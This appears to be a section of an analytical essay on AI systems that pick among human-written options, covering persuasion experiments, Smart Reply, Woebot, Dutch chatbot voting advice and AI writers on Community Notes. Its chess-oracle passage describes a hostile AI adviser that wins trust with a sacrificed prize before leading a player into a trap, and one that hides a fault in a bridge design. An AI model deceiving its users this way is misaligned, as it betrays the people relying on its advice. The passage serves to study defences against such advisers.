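None of these studies compared people who read human-written texts picked by an AI with people from the same population who read an AI's free-text answers. The nearest is an experiment in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, where some participants saw a box with a direct answer above slanted search results and others saw only the results. The results alone raised support for the promoted candidate by 44.1%, and the results with the box raised it by 48.7%. With about 210 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance. People who saw the box clicked on fewer results, so a direct answer may reduce how much people check for themselves before it changes what they conclude.

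A proper comparison would need little more than Tappin's design with two extra groups. The foundation could send some donors a random letter from its list of 20, some a letter the AI picks for them from the list, and some a new letter the AI writes, and let others chat with the AI. The difference between the first two groups would measure the effect of selection. Comparing the second and third groups would measure how much more the AI raises by writing, and comparing the third and fourth would measure how much more it raises through conversation. If the AI's own letters raised no more than its picks, the foundation would lose no donations by having the AI choose from the list instead of writing letters.

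### Chess advisers that may want the player to lose

The persuaders in these experiments pushed in a direction the researchers had assigned. A reader with a powerful oracle has a harder problem, because the adviser knows far more than the reader and may secretly aim to make the reader fail. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, including Armstrong, proposed a way to study this problem in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020).

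A player of ordinary strength receives advice before each move from a program that plays far better. At the start of the game, the program is randomly assigned either to help the player win or to try to make the player lose. The player knows the odds but not the assignment, and a hostile program is likely enough that always following the advice is worse than always ignoring it.

A hostile adviser that suggests plainly bad moves will give itself away. It needs moves that look good but turn out badly several moves later, so it has to understand how people see the board as well as how to play. The strongest move can look absurd to a person, so a friendly adviser may do better to suggest a weaker move that the player can understand, and a hostile adviser can imitate that.

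An adviser that can only name a chess move is a chooser, and its list is the legal moves. Nobody has screened that list, and in many positions most legal moves are mistakes. The list is therefore worse than the one a funding board gets after its programme officer has rejected the obvious failures. The player can at least study the position before moving, as the board can read proposal 7 before it pays.

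Miller and colleagues use a simpler game to show when advice from a doubtful source is worth taking. A prize lies behind one of N doors, and only the adviser knows which. Following the advice wins whenever the adviser is friendly, while a random guess wins one time in N. With 20 doors, the player should follow the advice if the adviser is more than 5% likely to be friendly, because a hostile adviser can do no worse than point to an empty door.

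When a list includes a harmful option, how much the player needs to trust the adviser depends on how bad the worst option is, even if the number of options stays the same. Suppose one of the 20 doors hides a loss ten times as large as the prize, and the player may decline to open any door. A friendly adviser would lead the player to the prize and a hostile one to the loss, so following the advice is better on average than declining only if the player is more than about 91% sure that the adviser is friendly.

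Trusting the adviser can also hurt the player. In another of the paper's games, the player opens two doors in turn and gets advice before each. One door hides a great prize, another a small one, and the rest nothing. A friendly adviser points to the great prize first. A hostile adviser would never do that, so a player who finds the great prize can safely follow the second piece of advice too.

Then Miller and colleagues add a trap that goes off only if the player opens it second and takes away much more than the great prize is worth. If the great prize is worth 10, the small one 1, and the trap takes away 100, a hostile adviser will give away the 10 to win the player's trust. A player who is 90% sure that the adviser is friendly loses 9.1 on average by following the second piece of advice, but only 5.2 by opening one of the 19 remaining doors at random. A foundation whose AI has picked well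 for ten years on small grants would be in the same position when it first asks the AI about a very large one.

The chess paper is a proposal and reports no games. It says the method would be of little use against an oracle that can talk people into acting against their own interests, and warns that training advisers to deceive could produce something dangerous. In one of its examples, a hostile adviser helps someone design a virtual bridge with a hidden fault, and an engineer later builds from the plans.

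Two of the earlier experiments come closest to testing a deliberately biased AI that can only choose among human-written texts. Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to sort other people's posts and then inserted hostile ones into some participants' feeds. Tappin and colleagues trained a model to pick whichever ad would change a person's mind. In both experiments, the researchers fixed the bias in advance, so the chooser could not work out how to seem trustworthy, and they did not ask readers to judge whether to trust it. The results show how much a slanted selection can move people who aren't on their guard, but they don't show how well a suspicious board would do against the hostile chooser in the np calculation.

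A method in the chess paper would suit such a test. To find out whether the player is listening, it has the player choose a move before seeing the advice, then either keep that move or switch to one the adviser suggested. The foundation could do the same with 20 old proposals whose results it knows and the board doesn't. The board would choose a favourite, receive a proposal number from an AI that staff had secretly instructed to pick either well or badly, and then keep its choice or switch. The board's first choice would show what it would have done without the AI, which a comparison with a random draw can't show.

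Suppose the board's own favourites would help 1,200 people on average, a friendly AI's picks 1,800, and a hostile AI's picks 300. If the board always switches to the AI's picks, it gains on average only when the chance that the AI is friendly is above 60%. If the board can recognise half of the hostile picks by reading the proposals, and never rejects a friendly one, the threshold falls to 43%. Staff could then repeat the test with an AI that is allowed to explain its pick, and see whether the explanations lower the threshold, because the board spots more bad advice, or raise it, because the hostile AI can defend its picks more convincingly.

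## Deployed systems that pick from human-written material

The experiments on people were short, and the researchers decided beforehand what could appear in them. Companies also run systems that pick from human-written material for years, with users who adapt to them. Records from these systems can show how often people accept an AI's picks and how quickly an AI's share of a list grows, which a five-minute experiment cannot. Causes are much harder to identify from these records, because the companies often change the list, the chooser and the rules at the same time.

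| System | Who wrote the options | Who picked | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Reply (email) | Email users, whose common sentences Google collected | A neural network picked three, then the user picked one or none | Human raters, before release |
| Woebot (mental health) | The company that made it | Software | The company, before release |
| Chatbots giving voting advice | Political parties, by standing for election | The chatbot | Nobody before the voter read the advice |
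| Community Notes (corrections on X) | Volunteers and AI programs | Volunteers' ratings, which an algorithm combined | AI filters, then the volunteers |

### Smart Reply and the missing "no"

In 2016 Google's email app Inbox offered three short replies under some messages, and a user could answer by tapping one. Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016) report in *Smart Reply* that people used these suggestions for 10% of the replies they sent from phones.

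The neural network behind Google's Smart Reply could compose its own replies, but Google restricted it to a fixed set of sentences. The network had learned from real emails, so the most likely reply might be misspelled ("your the best!"), too familiar ("thanks hon!") or rude.

Google built that set from the few million sentences its users sent most often, rather than writing new ones. The team defined about 100 meanings, such as "thanks" and "sounds good", and gave three to five example sentences for each. A program then spread these labels to similar sentences and proposed new meanings for sentences that fitted none. Finally, human raters judged whether the sentences that best matched each meaning belonged there, which is a narrower question than whether a sentence is fit to send. "Thanks hon!" does express thanks, so a rater who answered only the narrower question would have approved it.

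For each email, the network searched a list of sentences for the one the user was most likely to send. It was strongly biased toward positive replies. For "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", nine of its ten most likely replies were acceptances and the tenth was a question about the time. Kannan and colleagues suggest that people may accept more often than they refuse, and that those who refuse may prefer to do it less directly.

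The second reason can hide the preference of a large minority. Suppose that of 100 people, 60 would accept an invitation, using three wordings with 20 people each, and 40 would decline, using 20 different apologies with two people each. The three most likely replies are then all acceptances, although 40% of people would decline. A foundation that trained its AI to predict which proposal the board would fund might have the same problem, because each unusual proposal would be unlikely on its own even if the board often funded unusual ones.

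Google dealt with this by writing rules for the three suggestions. No two could have the same meaning. If at least one of the top two was positive and none of the three was negative, the system searched again among the refusals only and put the best one in third place. It did the reverse when every suggestion was a refusal. For the meeting, users saw "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can" and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow". The people who wrote the rule decided that users offered an acceptance should also be offered a refusal, whatever the network predicted.

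Of the suggestions people used, 45% came from the first position, 35% from the second and 20% from the third. Kannan and colleagues take the last figure as a sign that variety matters. But the first suggestion was also the one the network rated most likely, so we can't tell from these numbers whether people preferred whatever came first or the better reply. Firmer evidence comes from an experiment in which Google switched off the variety rules for some users, who then clicked on suggestions about 7.5% less often, in relative terms. Google switched the rules off together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the guaranteed refusal. It also doesn't show whether people accepted invitations they would otherwise have declined, which is the influence a system that chooses replies would most plausibly have.

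The system could also avoid a forced choice by suggesting nothing. A separate model first decided whether to show suggestions, and it allowed them for only about 11% of messages, leaving out open-ended questions and sensitive topics. When suggestions did appear, the user could ignore all three and type a reply.

*Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) describes a faster version that still searched a fixed set and kept the rule about refusals. Language models can now draft a full reply to each message, so email software no longer needs a fixed set, but the person writing can lose some control over the text. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) cites an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which people who received whole suggested emails finished faster but ended up editing someone else's text. Those who received one suggested sentence at a time felt more in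 control and wrote more original content.

### Woebot and the cost of getting a script approved

Smart Reply left the final choice to the user, whereas Woebot, a mental-health chatbot, sent its chosen reply directly to someone who might be in distress. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) dates Woebot to 2017. Its makers wrote the replies in advance, and software selected which one to send. The conversations used techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people notice and change unhelpful patterns of thinking.

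A clinician can read every reply before a patient does, but approving a reply doesn't test whether the software will use it appropriately. "That's a great goal" is a kind response to someone who wants to take a daily walk, but it is dangerous if the person has just described a plan to stop eating. Reading the script doesn't cover whole conversations either, since a bot with 1,000 replies can produce 10³⁰ different sequences of ten.

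Woebot's maker also tried letting an AI compose replies. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, by Campellone, Flom and colleagues, reports an exploratory randomised trial that the company ran itself. A trial can show the effect of limiting an AI to human-written replies by comparing people who use the same app with scripted replies and with composed ones. A trial that compares a chatbot with a waiting list measures the benefit of having a chatbot, which could be the same whether its replies are scripted or composed.

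Woebot closed on 30 June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told Aguilar (2025), a reporter at the health news site STAT, that it closed because meeting the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requirements for marketing authorisation was costly and difficult. According to Aguilar, this was already a problem before the company began working out how to add generative AI. If so, having a script that regulators could read in full did not make approval affordable. In 2021, the FDA had given the company's treatment for postnatal depression a "breakthrough" designation, meant to speed up review. Darcy also said that AI was moving faster than the FDA could regulate it (STAT, *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down*, 2025). This is one founder's account, and competition from free general-purpose chatbots may have contributed.

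Generative therapy chatbots had no clearer route to approval. Aguilar reported in September 2025 that the FDA had yet to give their developers clear guidance on seeking it, and that unpredictable output was a concern. In November the FDA's advisory committee on digital health discussed a hypothetical generative chatbot that would be prescribed to adults with major depression. According to Orrick's *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025), the committee made recommendations on labelling, use within clinical care, the evidence needed before sale and monitoring after sale. Monitoring matters more for a bot that composes its replies than for one that picks from human-written answers.

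Joe Braidwood decided that even this would not be enough. He closed Yara AI, a therapy app he had launched the year before, because he thought AI chatbots too dangerous for people with serious mental-health problems (Lazzaro, 2025, *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*). Two closures can't establish which design is better for patients, but they do suggest that the scripted design has a commercial problem and the generative one a safety problem.

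### Asking a chatbot which party to vote for

In a national election, the options are public and few, and people outside the AI company drew them up. In October 2025, a week before the Dutch general election, the Dutch data protection authority published a test of the chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat. The authority gave them descriptions of fictional voters, each typical of one party's supporters, and asked for voting advice. According to Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025), the chatbots had to name the three parties that fitted best.

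Chatbots used as voting aids put one of two Dutch parties first in more than 56% of cases. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives 30% for the far-right Party for Freedom (PVV) and 25% for the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. For one chatbot, the two parties' joint share was above 80%, according to *AP warns* (2025), a press release from the privacy watchdog, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The chatbots almost never put four other parties first, among them the Christian Democrats, even for voters whose views exactly matched those parties' positions.

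Press reports give different numbers of voter profiles. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*, say there were 200 for each party in parliament, while Al Jazeera gives 1,500 in all, which would be 100 each for 15 parties. If the profiles were spread evenly over 15 parties, any two parties together would be the right answer for 2 in 15 of them, or 13%, whatever the total. The chatbots named one of two parties 56% of the time, so at least 43 answers in every 100 sent a voter to one of those two when another party fitted better.

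Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, said that one party on each side had "sucked up all the votes" in its corner. An AI that always gives its likeliest answer could produce this without being biased toward any party. Suppose that, for a left-leaning profile, an AI gives GroenLinks-PvdA a probability of 30%, two smaller left-wing parties 25% each and a fourth 20%. If it always names the likeliest party, GroenLinks-PvdA gets every recommendation for that profile with a lead of only five points. Smart Reply's acceptances crowded out its refusals in a similar way, but Google noticed and wrote a rule to prevent it.

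The parties that chatbots favour can also change with the question. IO+'s *AI knows who you should vote for* reports a smaller Dutch test that asked roughly which party would be good for the country. ChatGPT named the centrist party D66 three quarters of the time, and Grok usually named the liberal-conservative VVD. Neither party often came first in the authority's test. Gemini changed its advice, partly because of earlier chats, and Microsoft's Copilot refused to give any.

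A strict list of parties would probably have changed little in the 2025 test. The chatbots already knew the national parties but made mistakes in choosing among them. A list would have removed any text they wrote around a party's name, including false claims about its programme, but the same two parties could still have come first. A fixed order would have added the position effects that language models show with other lists. Without an entry for "no advice", Copilot would have had to pick a party.

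A list of parties might have helped much more in March 2026, when the authority repeated the test before municipal elections and added Claude, because the chatbots largely overlooked local parties. Welingelichte Kringen's *Chatbots die stemadvies geven, negeren lokale partijen, klaagt AP* reports that a local party came first in 1% of the cases where a chatbot gave a first choice, though local parties had won 36% of the vote at the previous elections. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a 36% vote share does not mean that a local party was the best match for 36% of the test voters. But according to Security.NL's *AP adviseert opnieuw om AI-chatbots niet te gebruiken voor stemadvies*, the chatbots could hardly name any local parties. The authority suggests this is because training data contains less about them. Putting the party names from the ballot paper into the prompt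 would at least let the chatbot pick them, though it would still know little about their positions.

The chatbots in the second test declined to give advice in only 7% of requests. A Dutch minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the earlier findings were part of the reason for talks with companies that offer language models. The authority wants those companies to block voting advice altogether, much as chatbots refuse to help with improvised weapons.

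### The older voting aids, and one that an AI wrote

The authority compared the chatbots with StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established Dutch websites that ask voters about 30 statements and compare their answers with each party's position. These websites keep to a fixed list more strictly than any chatbot does, and anyone can look up how they reach a result.

They still leave whoever picks the statements with a good deal of influence. Suppose a voter agrees with party X on 8 of 10 statements about immigration and 10 of 20 about other subjects, and with party Y on 5 and 12. X wins by 18 agreements to 17. If the makers replaced the immigration statements with ten more on other subjects, and the voter agreed with each party on those at the same rate as on the original 20, Y would win by 18 to 15. So the 2025 test measured how far the chatbots differed from the profiles and from these websites,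 but a different set of statements could have changed some of the websites' own results.

Before the 2026 elections, several voting aids used AI to write their statements. Joop's *Volgens AI vormen D66 en GL een partij* describes the resulting errors. One aid, Keus.nl, asked people in Gouda, an inland city, about managing the dunes, and could match them with Gouda Bewust, a party that doesn't exist. Its maker shut it down after about 70,000 uses, once parties had begun to talk about legal action. Correctly counting how often users agreed with each party would not have fixed these errors, because the entries themselves were wrong. The AI that wrote them had little information about Gouda, and any checking failed to catch the question about dunes.

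People also click at random on statements they don't understand, according to Jianlong Zhu, a researcher whom Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien interviewed. Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University has been helping to develop a chatbot that explains difficult terms in the statements but doesn't suggest a party. Researchers write its limited set of answers. The design is fairly safe, since a bad pick gives the voter an irrelevant explanation instead of the wrong party.

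An AI that writes its own answers may be able to inform voters about party positions without swaying them. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025) tested a chatbot that looks up those positions and explains them in its own words. The paper reports that the chatbot did not change how people evaluated the parties. The chatbot was designed for balance, so this is weak evidence about ChatGPT.

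None of the Dutch tests involved real voters taking the advice, so they don't show whether anyone changed a vote. They can show that the picks were wrong for the profiles. A record of real conversations could not show this, because nobody would know which party truly suited each user.

### Community Notes after AI writers joined

On X, volunteers propose short notes correcting misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. An open-source algorithm shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed letting AI write notes as well, while only people would rate them. X admitted the first AI writers in September 2025.

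AI accounts' share of the displayed notes grew quickly. Columbia Journalism Review reported an early count in which eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reported that by November the most prolific contributor was an AI account, which had published 1,143 notes since the start of September. Indicator, the publication Mantzarlis writes for, put the AI share of helpful notes at 11% in December and about 18% in early January.

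In June 2026, a single AI writer run by X's own staff produced 52% of the notes that X displayed. It wrote 41% of all proposed notes, received 22% of the ratings and accounted for 55% of the views of displayed notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. Miller and colleagues are evaluating their own product, but X publishes the notes and ratings, so other people can recount them.

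It is less clear whether AI notes add to human ones or replace them. Miller and colleagues call them additive and report that the number of notes displayed per day rose 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. If people produced 100 displayed notes a day before AI writers arrived, the total is now 186. If X's writer still accounts for 52% of them, as it did in June, everyone else, including other AI writers, produces about 89. Human output would then have fallen by more than a tenth. That share may have changed by September, and people may have written less for reasons unrelated to AI, but the figures fit a mixture of addition and replacement better than pure addition.

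Among posts with a displayed note, 42% have no note that a person proposed. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI's note, found it good enough and didn't write another. That is plausible, but some would have written one if the AI hadn't done so first. When X's AI writer and someone else both proposed a note on a post, the AI was first 60% of the time, not counting notes it later deleted. X could find out how many people would have written notes by keeping its AI off a random tenth of posts and counting the human notes there. It already did something similar in June, when its AI writer could submit a second note from another model on a random 10% of posts.

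### How people rate the AI's notes

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X. X displayed about 13% of the AI's notes, compared with 18% of human notes, but the AI's display rate was higher than that of 85% of individual human writers. These results can both be true if a few skilled people write many of the successful human notes and the typical volunteer does much worse. Volunteers rejected only 1.1% of the AI's notes as unhelpful, compared with 4.1% of human notes.

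Their writer was at a disadvantage because its notes arrived late and so received fewer ratings, and the algorithm penalises notes with few ratings. X's own writer is usually early, so part of its success may be due to speed, which a comparison of displayed notes can't separate from quality.

Ratings given to X's writer are also more likely to go to notes that end up displayed (29%, compared with 17% for the people X designates as top writers), partly because of how it withdraws notes. A program checks the ratings every minute and can delete a note after only three if it predicts with high confidence that the note will fail, whereas a note needs about ten ratings to be displayed. Deleting failures early saves volunteers' time, but it also raises the 29% figure without making any note better. It gives the first three raters considerable power, because a note they dislike may be gone before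 a tenth person sees it.

Ratings measure agreement directly and accuracy only indirectly. As with an AI-drafted grant plan, approval does not protect against an error that people on both sides miss. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Allen and colleagues that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, but the study appeared in 2024, before AI writers joined.

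### What the AI decides before anyone rates

The volunteers decide whether each note is displayed, but X's AI writer has already made most of the choices by then. In June the largest stream of posts available to AI writers held 682,889 posts. A program that predicts which posts will earn a displayed note kept 116,649 of them. The writing models drafted notes for 76,787 posts, and after further AI checks the writer submitted notes on 8,981. X displayed notes on 946. The AI checks, which the volunteers cannot see, let through about one drafted post in nine, and the volunteers approved about one in ten of those submitted.

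Human notes give some idea of what the first filter misses. Of the posts on which people had written successful notes, 73% appeared in the stream and 56% remained after filtering. The AI writer could not have proposed anything for the other 44% through this route. Indicator raises a similar concern about AI contributors in general, saying they publish in languages and on topics "that reflect the bias of their algorithmic setup".

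An AI writer could skip misleading posts from one political party and correct those from another. Every note could be true, and people on both sides could rate each one helpful, yet readers would see only one party corrected. The raters couldn't prevent this, because they can approve a note only if somebody proposes it. Users have some control over the topics, since X builds the streams mostly from their requests for notes and their questions, such as whether a post is true. Other writers can fill the gaps, and 30% of posts with a displayed note have no AI proposal. Someone with the public data could test for one-sidedness by comparing how often the AI proposed notes on requested posts from each party.

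X uses the ratings to limit how many notes an AI writer can propose, a rule the foundation could copy for AI-drafted proposals. A writer's "hit rate" is its displayed notes minus those that volunteers judged unhelpful, as a share of its recent notes. At a hit rate of 10% a writer may submit 50 notes a day, and at 20% it may submit 500. This discourages spam, but it also gives more of the list to whichever writer best predicts the raters' judgments. Of 65 AI accounts that began the entry test, 19 were still active in June.

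*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a newer feature, Collaborative Notes, in which an experienced human writer flags a post and an AI drafts a note. Volunteers then rate the draft and can suggest changes in their own words, and the AI revises it. A person therefore decides that the post needs a note, whereas X's automated writer makes that decision alone. But the AI still writes every version and decides which suggestions to use.
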